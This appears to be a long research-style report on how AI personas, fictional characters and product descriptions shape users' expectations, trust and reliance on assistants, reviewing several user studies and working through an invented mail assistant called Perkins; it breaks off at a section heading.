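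People who read that the robots were real had more positive attitudes to using them, averaging 3.79 out of 5 against 3.24 in the fiction group. They were also less negative about interacting with robots in general. The two groups did not clearly differ in anxiety, or on a timed test meant to pick up attitudes that people don't report.

The manipulation only partly worked, though. Only 30 of the 64 people in the fiction group believed the robots were fictional, while 51 of the 72 in the other group believed they were real. Naneva also excluded 70 of the 230 people who completed the study because they had spent less than 18 seconds on the description, a limit chosen after seeing how long people took. Dropping people who didn't read the text is reasonable, but a limit chosen in advance would have been more convincing.

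In the second experiment, people saw pictures of either fictional robots, such as C-3PO from *Star Wars*, or real ones, such as Honda's Asimo. Those who saw real robots again had more positive attitudes, but this time the difference appeared on the timed test rather than in what people reported. Because the two experiments found the effect on different measures, their agreement is encouraging but not solid evidence.

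Neither experiment measured how capable people expected the robots to be. Both also compared a robot said to exist with one said not to, and people may prefer machines that work. An assistant marketed as "like JARVIS" is a different case because it is a real product with a fictional reference attached.

None of these studies gave two groups the same assistant, told one group that it was modelled on JARVIS or Samantha, and measured what each group expected. The nearest is work by Schneiders and colleagues, which *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* lists in a table of related research. It presented 150 people with fictional personal assistants whose bodies were more or less human-like, but it didn't vary their association with a famous character. Experiments that change an assistant's short description also come close, but they don't test the effect of a character. The evidence that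 a named fictional AI shapes what users expect of a real assistant therefore comes from surveys, interviews and inference.

### How expectations met the first voice assistants

The next link, from persona cue to expectation, has more direct evidence, some of it from when voice assistants were new. For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users between November 2014 and February 2015. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now and one used Cortana, with two people counted twice because they used both Siri and Google Now.

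All but one of the users in Luger and Sellen's study had started by playing with the assistant, for instance by asking for jokes or looking for the funny replies its makers had hidden. Luger and Sellen argue that this humour made the assistant seem more intelligent than it was, especially to people with little technical knowledge. One user recalled that Siri had trouble understanding her but "nailed the jokes". Google Now had much less personality. Its users described it as a tool, and their expectations were closer to what it could do.

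The humour that made an assistant likeable also seems to have misled people about its ability. But the evidence is 14 people's recollections, and Siri and Google Now differed in more than their sense of humour. The people who chose a plain search tool may also have wanted less from it from the start.

When Siri repeatedly failed at an important task, most users gave up on that task after two to six failures, and some kept the assistant only for simple jobs such as reminders. Even the two most committed users would not let it send a message until they had looked at the screen. The high expectations wasted people's time and made some feel stupid, but they probably caused few serious mistakes, because the failures were frequent and obvious.

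### What users expect of a chatbot in the browser

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people at a London university use Microsoft Edge's Copilot assistant, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant thought aloud while looking up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planning a weekend visit to a city.

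Participants' expectations came mostly from other software. The most common belief, which was roughly correct, was that Copilot ran a web search and summarised the results. Participants also carried over suspicions about search engines, such as that companies might be paying for prominence. Several assumed that Copilot would favour Microsoft's own pages, but they didn't much mind, because "that's just basic business". An assistant modelled on a loyal butler would instead lead users to assume that it puts their interests first.

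The participants knew that chatbots can make things up, and they said they would check anything with real consequences. In practice, seeing a citation often reassured them enough that they didn't open it. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and was pleased to see a link that seemed to come from a health service. When the interviewer asked what the website was about, it turned out to offer training called "Sage and Thyme" in how to talk to people in distress. The participant still thought the answer was probably right because it sounded logical.

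Seymour and colleagues didn't ask about films, and their participants may not have had any in mind, so a reviewer can't assume that every false expectation comes from fiction. A user who trusts an assistant's footnotes may have learned that trust from years of reading articles with accurate footnotes. The study also shows that errors have become harder to spot since Siri was giving wrong numbers, even though the model it tested is now several generations old.

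### Characters who are always right and models that usually are

AI characters in films rarely make small mistakes, because a scene in which JARVIS gets a date wrong would do little for the story. When a fictional computer does make an error, it tends to drive the plot, as HAL's does. Viewers learn to expect either a flawless servant or a dangerous one. Current AI models fit neither expectation, because they get most things right, including many that would defeat an expert, but fail at some easy tasks.

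One of the Copilot users in London said that a chatbot's answers sometimes made no sense, but only rarely, while another was startled to be shown "a random coffee shop in the middle of Belgium". A café in the wrong country is easy to spot, but other mistakes are harder to notice. When Seymour and colleagues went through Copilot's answers, they found that a spurious footnote was just as likely to look plausible as a mistake in the main text. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes than GPT-4 did, but a user who expects the assistant to be a flawless butler isn't checking for them.

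A model's reliability depends partly on how often its answers are correct. It also depends on whether the model outputs a guess or "I don't know" when it lacks the information to answer.

Suppose a user asks 100 questions and 20 of them are beyond the assistant. If it guesses on 60% of those, it gives 12 wrong answers and says it doesn't know 8 times. If it guesses on only 5%, it gives one wrong answer and says it doesn't know 19 times. Both versions answer 80 questions correctly, so they would score the same on a test that counts only right answers. A company could replace one model with another behind the same butler's voice, and users couldn't tell from the voice that the assistant now guessed more or less often.

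### From scenes to a table

A designer can make the comparison between character and product in five steps:

1. Ask people from the intended audience what they remember the character doing. The designer's favourite scene may be one that nobody else recalls.
2. Turn each scene into a prediction about the product, in words a user might use, such as "it will tell me about anything urgent".
3. Label the prediction as competence, loyalty or autonomy.
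4. Next to it, write down what the product does, using test results and not the advertisement.
5. Add the mistake that someone who believed the prediction could make.

It helps to include both people who love gadgets and people who don't in the first step. Horstmann and Krämer found that people who were enthusiastic about technology tended to expect more of robots, while those who felt in control of technology tended to expect less. In Luger and Sellen's interviews, users with less technical knowledge also started out expecting more. The first people to buy a new assistant may be keen on it without knowing much about how it works.

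The list should also include the character's less friendly relatives, because a calm voice that runs the house could remind someone of HAL as easily as of JARVIS. Films offer a limited range of these. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used software to group the language in synopses of 113 films about AI, and from the groups they derived four ways of portraying it:

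| | For humanity | Against humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **An individual AI** | Support | Antagonist |
| **A system** | Generated | Institutional |

JARVIS would fit under support and HAL under antagonist. Peiro and colleagues studied films and not their audiences, so the table lists portrayals that people could remember but doesn't measure which ones they do. It also covers little of the kind of loyalty that matters most in a product. Buyers of a calendar app might reasonably ask whether it works for them or for the company that sells it, but few worry that it will turn against humans.

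### An example: the butler who reads the mail

Perkins is an imaginary mail and calendar assistant with a polite English voice and the slogan "Consider it done". Its launch film shows it clearing a busy inventor's inbox while he gets dressed. The film never mentions JARVIS, so the persona is an allusion.

Perkins can read one mail account and one calendar. Every morning it summarises the new mail and flags anything urgent. In its maker's tests, it missed one in 50 urgent messages. It accepts or declines meeting invitations by itself. It drafts other replies but can't send them until the user approves. All these details are invented.

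| Kind | What a user might expect | What Perkins does | Mistake the user could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | "It will tell me about anything urgent." | Misses about 1 urgent message in 50 | Stops opening the inbox and misses a deadline |
| Competence | "It gets the details right." | Usually copies them correctly, but sometimes fills a gap with a plausible guess | Approves a reply with an invented flight number |
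| Competence | "It knows everything about my life." | Sees one mail account and one calendar | Lets it accept a dinner on the night of the school play |
| Loyalty | "It will stop me from embarrassing myself." | Sends whatever the user approves, without comment | Sends an angry reply to the whole office |
| Loyalty | "It works only for me." | Lists restaurants that pay its maker first | Books the first suggestion without comparing |
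| Autonomy | "Once I've asked, it's done." | Leaves most replies waiting for approval | Assumes that a reply has gone when it is still a draft |
| Autonomy | "It might write to people behind my back." | Can't send anything except answers to invitations without approval | Refuses it access and goes on sorting the mail by hand |

The first six mistakes come from expecting too much, and most are forms of overreliance. The last comes from expecting the wrong kind of danger and leads to underreliance. The same persona could easily cause overreliance in some users and underreliance in others, so the average of their expectations might look sensible even if hardly any user's expectations were right.

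The two rows on autonomy also show that a single character can create conflicting expectations. Penn State describes research in which older adults felt most comfortable with robots as helpers and butlers, and seemed less likely to use robots that make their own decisions. A traditional butler waits for instructions, but JARVIS often acts without them, and "Consider it done" suggests that Perkins will too. Some users will choose Perkins because they expect it to wait for instructions, and others because they expect it to take initiative.

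### Which gaps matter most

A large gap can be harmless if users discover it on the first day. Someone who asks Perkins about the school play will soon learn that it can't see the family calendar on the kitchen wall. Small gaps can be worse because users take so long to notice them.

Suppose a user receives two urgent messages every working day. Perkins will miss one about every five weeks. If the misses are independent of one another, about 45% of such users (0.98⁴⁰) would have all 40 of their urgent messages flagged in the first four weeks, and some of the others wouldn't notice a miss. By then, many users could have stopped opening the inbox. Siri's users in 2014 had no chance to form this habit, because the assistant failed them within days.

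A reviewer can measure the gap between what users expect and what the assistant does by asking users for a number. Horstmann and Krämer asked separately what people wanted from a robot and what they expected. Six of their 13 students wanted a robot capable of empathy, while eight expected that robots would not be. Asking users what they would like Perkins to do will therefore reveal their wishes rather than their expectations. The reviewer can instead ask, "Of the next 50 urgent messages, how many will Perkins flag?" and compare the answer with the 49 that it flags on average.

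To test whether the persona is responsible, the reviewer could show the butler to one group and the same product with a plain name and voice to another. If people expect 40 from the plain version and the correct 49 from the butler, the persona has made expectations more accurate. If they expect all 50 from the butler, they are wrong about only one message, but checking will seem pointless to them. Asking everyone afterwards whether the assistant reminded them of a character would give a first hint about the role of fiction, but a proper test would need a third group, who see the butler and read that JARVIS inspired it.

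Some gaps are easier to close by changing the product than by changing what people expect. If enough users think a butler would stop them from sending an angry message to the whole office, the maker of Perkins could add a warning before such replies go out. Labelling unsent replies as drafts would be even easier. The missed urgent messages are harder to fix, because no current model will flag every one, and a butler who says "Consider it done" gives users no reason to check for any that were missed.

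## Choosing the name and description

The name and short description are the easiest parts of a persona to change, and users usually see them before the assistant has done anything. The maker of Perkins, the imaginary mail assistant, could replace "butler" with "trainee" without changing the software. Researchers test the effect of such changes by giving people the same assistant under different descriptions. They have studied how persona cues affect expectations and trust, and in a few experiments also behaviour, but none of the experiments used a named fictional character.

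### Two rival predictions

Suppose Anna and Ben each use an assistant called Perkins for a week, and it makes the same mistakes for both. Anna has read that Perkins is a seasoned butler, while Ben has read that it is a trainee. Assimilation theory holds that people adjust what they perceive to fit what they expected, so Anna would think better of Perkins than Ben does. Contrast theory holds that people judge the gap between what they expected and what they got, so Ben would be more pleasantly surprised than Anna.

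A simple formula covers both predictions:

rating afterwards = experience + k × (expectation − experience)

Here "experience" is the rating the assistant would have earned with no description. A positive k moves the rating towards the expectation, which is assimilation, and a negative k moves it away, which is contrast. If k is zero, the description doesn't affect the rating. For example, if someone expected a 5 but would have given the assistant 4 out of 5 with no description, they give it 4.5 when k is 0.5 and 3.5 when k is −0.5. This formula simplifies the two theories, which differ on the sign of k.

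### The toddler who booked flights

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna et al., 2020) tests the two theories against each other. It uses "conceptual metaphor" to mean a short description that suggests what a system can do and how it will behave. It gives "an experienced butler" as one example but doesn't test it.

Five customer-support workers typed the replies to participants, who believed they were chatting with a bot to plan a holiday from Montreal. This method is known as "Wizard of Oz". The workers looked up flights and hotels in a small database, kept their tone neutral, and apologised when a question went beyond it. They didn't know which description each participant had read. The method gave the "bot" human-level ability, so the weakness of chatbots in 2020 can't explain the results.

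Before the chat, most participants read that the bot was "modeled after" one of four characters. Khadpe and colleagues chose the four after asking 50 people to rate how warm and competent each description sounded:

| | Sounds less competent | Sounds more competent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sounds warmer** | Toddler | Trained professional travel assistant |
| **Sounds less warm** | Inexperienced teenager | Shrewd travel executive |

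A control group read no description. After dropping 13 people who suspected that a human was typing, the researchers had 140 participants. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, were:

| | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt, after the chat | 4.25 | 3.42 |
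| Willingness to cooperate with it, after the chat | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The order reversed, as contrast theory predicts. Each extra point of expected usability lowered the later score by about 0.6 points (k ≈ −0.6 in the formula).

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that users are less forgiving of mistakes by systems that sound competent, but their ratings suggest a milder effect. Systems described as a professional or an executive also did better than users had expected (3.58, against an expected 3.10), so on average these users were pleasantly surprised, though less so than users who expected a toddler. The control group expected nearly as much (2.99) as people who read about a professional, so leaving the description blank did not keep expectations low.

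By contrast, people who read a warmer description of the bot were more willing to cooperate (4.23 against 3.85) and wrote more, about 101 words per conversation against 82. This looks like assimilation, but the evidence is weak, because the warmer description made no clear difference to people's intention to adopt the bot, or even to how warm it seemed afterwards.

The next study used five warm descriptions of increasing competence, with about 20 people for each. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the trained professional. The last three are too close to tell apart in groups this small, so nearly all the benefit of underselling came from the toddler. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a theory that may explain this, in which a favourable surprise draws attention and so affects people's judgement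 more than a good result they expected. People would be surprised that a toddler, but not a recent graduate, could compare return flights from Berlin.

In the final study, 80 new people only read a description of the system and said how likely they were to try it. Interest averaged 2.95 for the competent descriptions and 1.50 for the others, so the descriptions that users liked most after using the system would have put most of them off trying it. The trained professional scored highest, at 3.35. The toddler, which was popular with people who had used the system, scored 1.63.

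The results don't suggest that a company would end up with more users by making its product sound less competent, for example by calling it a toddler, although designers sometimes take from this work the advice to promise little and deliver a lot. Sounding competent raised interest in trying the system by 1.45 points and lowered the wish to keep it by 0.83 points. One figure can't be subtracted from the other because they come from different people answering different questions.

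Khadpe and colleagues suggest two compromises, neither of which they tested. The assistant could attract people with a description that makes it sound competent and then lower their expectations as soon as the conversation starts, or it could introduce itself as a trainee who will grow into a professional. The trainee description is at least consistent, whereas the first compromise requires a company to advertise a claim that it already plans to take back.

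They also asked people to rate the public descriptions of five real chatbots, including Microsoft's Xiaoice and Tay. Xiaoice, an "empathetic ear", gained millions of users, while Microsoft withdrew Tay, the AI with "no chill", after it attracted trolls. All five descriptions sounded about as competent as a graduate or a professional, so competence can't explain why some chatbots did better than others. Tay's description did sound much colder, but the products differed in many other ways, and Khadpe and colleagues accept that metaphors don't fully explain the results.

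The studies' main limitation for understanding overreliance is that they measured whether participants intended to keep using the bot. Participants chatted with it for 15 to 20 minutes while its operators tried to be accurate, and nobody had to decide whether to accept a wrong answer. A pleasantly surprised user might keep using the assistant and still check its answers, or might be so impressed that they stop checking, and both would score high on intention to adopt.

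### Caring, manipulative or neither

Users can observe an assistant's competence for themselves, at least in part, but its motives are much harder to observe. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to try a chatbot for mental health support and judge whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, some read that the chatbot cared about their well-being, some that it would try to manipulate them, and the rest that it had no motives. About half of each group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and the others to a version of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA.

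According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those who read a description of the chatbot as caring believed it, as did 79% of those who read a neutral description, but only 44% of those who read that it was manipulative.

For the GPT-3 chatbot, Pataranutaporn and colleagues give these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, in their supplementary tables:

| | Described as caring | Described as having no motives | Described as manipulative |
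|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Effective at mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Generally helpful | 4.96 | 4.24 | 4.50 |

The differences in the last row could be due to chance. In the other rows, people mostly found what the description had led them to expect, as assimilation theory predicts. The caring description made the chatbot seem more effective as well as kinder. Compared with the neutral description, the manipulative one lowered trust but barely changed the other ratings.

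The descriptions hardly changed ELIZA's ratings. Its trustworthiness was 1.83, 1.88 and 2.02 under the caring, neutral and manipulative descriptions. People said it was repetitive and made little sense, and a favourable description did not make up for that. Similarly, Siri's early users had high hopes but lost them because of its errors. ELIZA's results also imply that descriptions can do more for a fluent modern assistant than for an older, less capable one.

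MIT News also reports a feedback loop, in which conversations grew more positive when users thought the chatbot was caring and more negative when they thought it was manipulative. The supplementary tables support the negative trend better than the positive one. Among people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative on two automatic measures. Among those who thought it was caring, the users' messages showed no clear trend, and the chatbot's became clearly more positive on only one measure. These groups also reflect what people ended up believing, so a bad conversation could have caused the suspicion rather than resulted from it.

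People here saw what they expected, whereas Khadpe's participants judged the bot by the gap between what they expected and what they got. One plausible reason is that half an hour of chat can't refute the claim that a chatbot cares, while a list of flights soon shows whether a travel bot is useful. If so, users will believe a description's claims about loyalty for longer than its claims about competence. The reverse would be better for Perkins's users, who will eventually discover that it misses urgent messages but may never notice that the restaurants it lists first have paid its maker.

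Fiction partly inspired the experiment. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?* (2023), Pataranutaporn cites the placebo effect and science-fiction stories about AI companions. In Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*, he recalls growing up with Doraemon, a cartoon robot cat who helps a struggling schoolboy, and says it gave him a more positive idea of AI. But participants read plain statements about the AI's motives, so the only evidence here that a character like Doraemon makes users more trusting is his own recollection.

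MIT News also warns that such descriptions might lead people to follow incorrect advice. The study measured ratings and did not test whether people followed such advice.

### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) also measured reliance in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They made three videos about large language models, each under five minutes. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video listed uses and gave tips for writing requests. The companion video compared talking to a language model to talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you".

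In November 2024, 470 people with little technical knowledge watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The companion video, which praised AI friendship for five minutes, raised the ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00, against 4.47 in the other groups) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), though the emotional ratings were still near the bottom of the scale. It made no difference to the ratings for bodily capacities such as feeling tired.

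Trust in the models' outputs was highest after the tool video, averaging 4.77, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, even though the companion group was the most inclined to see a mind in the models. People have good reason to trust a tool, since it is supposed to work, so "tool" is a less modest description than it sounds. The tips may also have raised trust, because people who have just learned how to get better answers may reasonably expect them.

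The follow-up took place in August 2025 with 604 new people. It repeated the videos and added a test of reliance:

1. Each person answered eight hard questions with two options, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach.
2. A fictitious assistant called Theta gave an answer and an explanation for each.
3. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Separately, half of the explanations contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that divers can visit a sunken city where diving is banned.
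4. The researchers counted how often people submitted the same answer as Theta.

| Video | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.487). People in every group relied heavily on Theta and agreed with about 80% of its wrong answers.

The videos had one effect on behaviour. All groups agreed less often with explanations that contradicted themselves, 62% of the time on average, but people who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that seeing language models as machines may keep users vigilant. Half of the contradictory answers were correct, though, so rejecting more of them does not necessarily mean making fewer mistakes. Across all groups, people were right about 45% of the time whether or not Theta had contradicted itself.

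The results also show how a change in people's beliefs about a model can have little effect on how often they agree with it. People who credited language models with more cognitive ability agreed with Theta more often, with about 18% higher odds of agreeing for each extra point on the seven-point scale. In the earlier study, the companion video raised that score by about half a point. Even if the whole relationship were causal, half a point would raise agreement only from 75% to just under 77%, which is too small a change for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

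This is the most direct evidence on whether a description changes reliance, and it gives little reason to worry that the word "companion" alone makes people accept false claims. But it covers one session of low-stakes trivia, and the videos described language models in general, while Theta had a neutral name and no personality. A persona that presents itself as a companion every day could have a larger effect, or users could stop noticing it.

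Wording that makes a product sound human has had equally mixed results. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pairs of imaginary products, such as two personal assistants or drones. One description in each pair used human-like language and the other did not, and people chose the product they would trust more. Overall they did not favour the human-like wording, and their choices depended more on the product and the kind of wording. In the first of two rounds, language that credited a product with thinking or knowing did seem to increase trust, and 64% of the people who chose an app called IntelliTrade had seen the human-like version. Nobody used the products, so this is evidence about first impressions.

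### The words people choose for themselves

Users already have their own descriptions of AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The largest were tools and brains (10% each), search engines (9%), and assistants and robots (8% each). Genies made up 4%, friends 2%, gods 1% and thieves 0.5%. Some people named the Terminator, and one compared AI to a fairy godmother.

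Over that period, the share of answers that made AI sound human rose by 34%. Answers also became warmer, but the competence they implied fell by 8%. A persona named Perkins and described as a butler would therefore have matched respondents' view of AI in 2024 better than one named Majel and described as a computer.

People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who chose a thief trusted it less. But the metaphors explain only a small part of the differences between people:

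| What the statistical model takes into account | Differences in trust explained | Differences in willingness to adopt explained |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, ethnicity, date and use of AI | 12% | 10% |
| Added by which of the 20 metaphors people chose | 3% | 2% |
| Added by how warm, competent and human-like their wording was | 6% | 5% |
| Everything together | 21% | 18% |

Cheng and colleagues say in their abstract that metaphors and the perceptions behind them "strongly predict" trust and adoption, and give totals of 21% and 18%. More than half of each total comes from demographics and use of AI. The metaphor a person chooses, such as "genie" or "calculator", adds two or three percentage points, and the tone of their wording adds five or six more.

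Even these shares don't show what a company could achieve by choosing a different metaphor. People who already trust AI may choose friendlier comparisons for it, and a comparison users invent is different from one they read on a box. The survey is more useful for finding out what a word already means to people. Some who compared AI to a personal assistant added that it makes mistakes. "Assistant" may be a better word than "butler" for a product like Perkins, because people already expect assistants to make occasional mistakes.

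### How far the 2020 results carry over

Khadpe's bot performed at a human level because humans operated it, so better technology doesn't automatically make the results out of date. But users have changed. In 2020 hardly anyone booked a trip by chatting to a machine, and a bot described as a "toddler" that could do it was a novelty. Today that description would probably sound like a joke or false modesty.

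*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest modern test. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. A landing page first gave the model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, oversold the model to another third (for example, by presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5), and undersold it to the rest. Everyone then worked with the model on an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms.

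Before use, people who saw the overselling page rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who saw the underselling page rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed, but people still rated the oversold models higher. This is assimilation, with a positive k, the opposite of the 2020 result.

By design, two thirds of the participants whose model was oversold were using the weakest model in its family, and two thirds of those whose model was undersold were using the best. The weaker models still got higher ratings, which makes the result stronger than it looks. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not on the page. The page influenced users who were familiar with chatbots no less than other users, so general experience with AI doesn't seem to protect people from a good sales pitch.

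There was still a contrast effect, with ratings falling when a model did worse than people expected and rising when it did better. The quality of the finished work hardly predicted these changes. Users seem to have formed their first impression of the model from its description and then adjusted it too little.

One result comes closer to measuring reliance. For the acronyms, oversold participants handed in text about twice as similar to the model's wording as undersold participants did (0.32 against 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1). They may have deferred to a model they thought was brilliant, but they also mostly had weaker models, which could explain the difference. Comparing people who used the same model under different descriptions would better isolate the effect of the description.

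Besides their dates, the two studies differ in how they described the assistant and in the tasks they used. Users may take a page of scores more seriously than the word "toddler", because the scores look like a factual claim and "toddler" is plainly a figure of speech. A trip plan can be checked against requirements, but whether an acronym is funny is a matter of opinion. *Watching AI Think* (2026) suggests that both responses can occur with a single chatbot. When the chatbot displayed its "thinking" in the style of an expert, some participants became more willing to follow its suggestions, and several expected more personal or sophisticated suggestions than it gave.

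The 2020 findings that descriptions change what people expect and that competent-sounding ones attract them look safe to use now. The finding that modest descriptions make people like an assistant more after using it looks much weaker. It depended mostly on the toddler description, and Morabito and colleagues found that undersold models got lower ratings even after people had used them. The newest model they tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and models have improved a good deal since. As mistakes become rarer and harder to spot, users get fewer chances to correct the expectations set by an inflated description, so assimilation will probably become more common.

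### A name for the butler

Perkins's maker has at least five options. The benefits and drawbacks below are inferences from these experiments, none of which tested a butler or a mail assistant.

| Description | Likely gain | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| "Perkins, your butler. Consider it done." | Sounds warm and competent, so more people try it | Expectations stay too high, and nobody checks for missed messages |
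| "Perkins, a trainee butler" | Mistakes come as less of a shock | Fewer people try it, and some go on sorting mail that it would sort well |
| "Perkins, a friend in your inbox" | Seems more caring and trustworthy | Suggests a loyalty that users can't check and that the paid restaurant listings contradict |
| "Perkins, a tool for sorting mail" | Makes the job clear | People may trust its output more, and look for mistakes less |
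| "Perkins, a program that predicts which mail is urgent" | May make users quicker to notice contradictions | Sounds dull, and they may also reject good suggestions |

*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues for metaphors that discourage treating language models as people, because so much else about the products encourages it. It points out that the smallest type on Claude's start page in January 2026 was the warning that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes. The argument is reasonable, but for Perkins the results on reliance are too weak to justify giving up the butler on those grounds alone. The slogan, "Consider it done", is a bigger problem than the word "butler", which only suggests a role, because the slogan is false whenever a reply is still waiting for approval.

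The maker could keep the name and replace the slogan with a description of the job: "Perkins sorts your mail and drafts replies for you to approve. It can miss urgent messages, so look through your inbox once a day." This still makes Perkins sound competent, and it shows users which check they still need to make. Giving only the figure of one miss in 50 would probably help users less, because both Khadpe and Inie cite earlier research in which performance figures did not give people an accurate idea of how a system behaves.

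The name has the least evidence behind it. Khadpe, Pataranutaporn and Chen varied descriptions, and Morabito's landing pages changed the model's name and its scores together. None of these studies compared "Perkins" with "Mail Assistant" while keeping everything else the same. The maker could do so before launch by asking two groups the question about the next 50 urgent messages, showing each group a different name above the same description. If the answers match, the marketing department can choose the name. If people expect more from Perkins, the line about checking the inbox needs to be on the first screen, in type as large as the name.

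## Setting warmth, voice and human-likeness

Users encounter an assistant's tone in every reply, though they may read the product's description only once. Perkins's maker has to decide how friendly the assistant sounds, whether it shows sympathy or says "I", and whether it speaks aloud and in what kind of voice. Experiments on these settings mostly test how persona cues affect trust, and only a few measure behaviour. The experiments vary general features such as friendliness, not resemblance to JARVIS or Samantha.

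These settings can also change the content of the answers. Unlike a change in marketing, an instruction to be friendlier becomes part of the model's input and may affect how accurate its answers are.

### Friendliness and competence

Much of the best evidence on friendliness comes from *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026). The 115 participants, whose average age was 21, chatted with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and of competence. These 58 tried all nine combinations and rated each from 1 to 7 after two exchanges.

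The table shows how far the average ratings moved from their value at the lowest level:

| Rating | Medium competence | Maximal competence | Medium warmth | Maximal warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +1.97 | +2.31 | +0.54 | +0.60 |
| Human-likeness | No clear effect | No clear effect | +1.02 | +1.31 |
| Usefulness | +2.56 | +3.02 | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Frustration | −1.95 | −2.16 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
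| How warm it seemed | +1.12 | +0.86 | +1.75 | +2.83 |
| How competent it seemed | +2.47 | +2.97 | +0.44 | +0.40 |

Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, but only warmth made the chatbot seem more human. Making Perkins chattier may therefore make it seem more human while raising trust only slightly.

The size of the competence effect needs careful interpretation. Kadambi and colleagues measured how competent the chatbot seemed but not how often it was right, and a model instructed to be incompetent may well give worse answers. If it did, the participants who trusted it less were right to do so. They also answered only one question about trust, and someone who has just asked about cell division is probably thinking of the chatbot's ability rather than its intentions.

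### Why more warmth stops helping

Medium warmth produced 90% of the total effect on trust and 78% of that on human-likeness. Participants rated the maximal version more than a point warmer than the medium one but did not trust it more.

The trust gained from competence levelled off too, though apparently for a different reason, as the maximal version seemed only half a point more competent than the medium one. For each extra point of perceived competence, trust rose by about 0.8 points on the step up to the medium version and 0.7 on the step from medium to maximal. The corresponding figures for perceived warmth were 0.3 and 0.05.

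The experiment doesn't explain the difference. The lowest level of warmth may sound rude rather than neutral, so the first increase removes an irritation and the second has none left to remove. Or people may find effusive friendliness insincere. Kadambi and colleagues write that high friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human and more frustrating, but they found no significant combined effect of friendliness and competence on human-likeness (p = 0.154).

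Here is how Perkins might open the day at each level:

| Warmth | Perkins's greeting |
|---|---|
| Minimal | "Three urgent messages." |
| Medium | "Good morning. Three messages look urgent." |
| Maximal | "Good morning! I know how hard this week has been, and we'll get through these three together." |

Going from the first greeting to the second could raise trust by about half a point. The third would add almost nothing more, and it takes longer to read. Medium warmth is therefore a sensible starting point, and anyone on the team who wants more should have to say what it is for.

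No one can copy the medium setting directly, however, because the instructions that Kadambi and colleagues published define warmth and competence but don't describe how each level should sound. "Medium" is defined only by the replies Gemini 2.0 produced. Perkins's maker could write five or six versions of the same replies, ask users how warm and trustworthy each one seems, and look for the point where trust stops rising with warmth.

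### Showing sympathy

The other 57 participants used versions that varied in cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). If a user writes that a client is furious about a late invoice, Perkins could show cognitive empathy by finding the invoice and drafting an explanation, and affective empathy by replying that it feels terrible about this too.

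Raising the chatbot's cognitive empathy from the lowest to the highest level increased trust by about 0.5 points, while doing the same with affective empathy made no clear difference. Both changes made the chatbot seem more human, by 0.37 points for cognitive empathy and 0.49 for affective empathy.

Participants hardly noticed the chatbot's extra understanding. The highest level of cognitive empathy raised their ratings of how well it took their perspective by only 0.31 points, compared with 0.80 for its competence. They may therefore have trusted it because its replies were more relevant, rather than because they felt understood. The distinction matters little for Perkins, since a draft that deals with the angry client is more useful than a sentence about how stressful angry clients are.

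Personal topics also made the chatbot seem more human than factual ones did, even with the same settings (4.09 against 3.32 in the group that varied warmth and competence). An assistant could therefore seem more human when a user asks for advice about a divorce than when they ask it to sort invoices. Trust didn't differ between personal and factual topics.

### Saying "I" and speaking aloud

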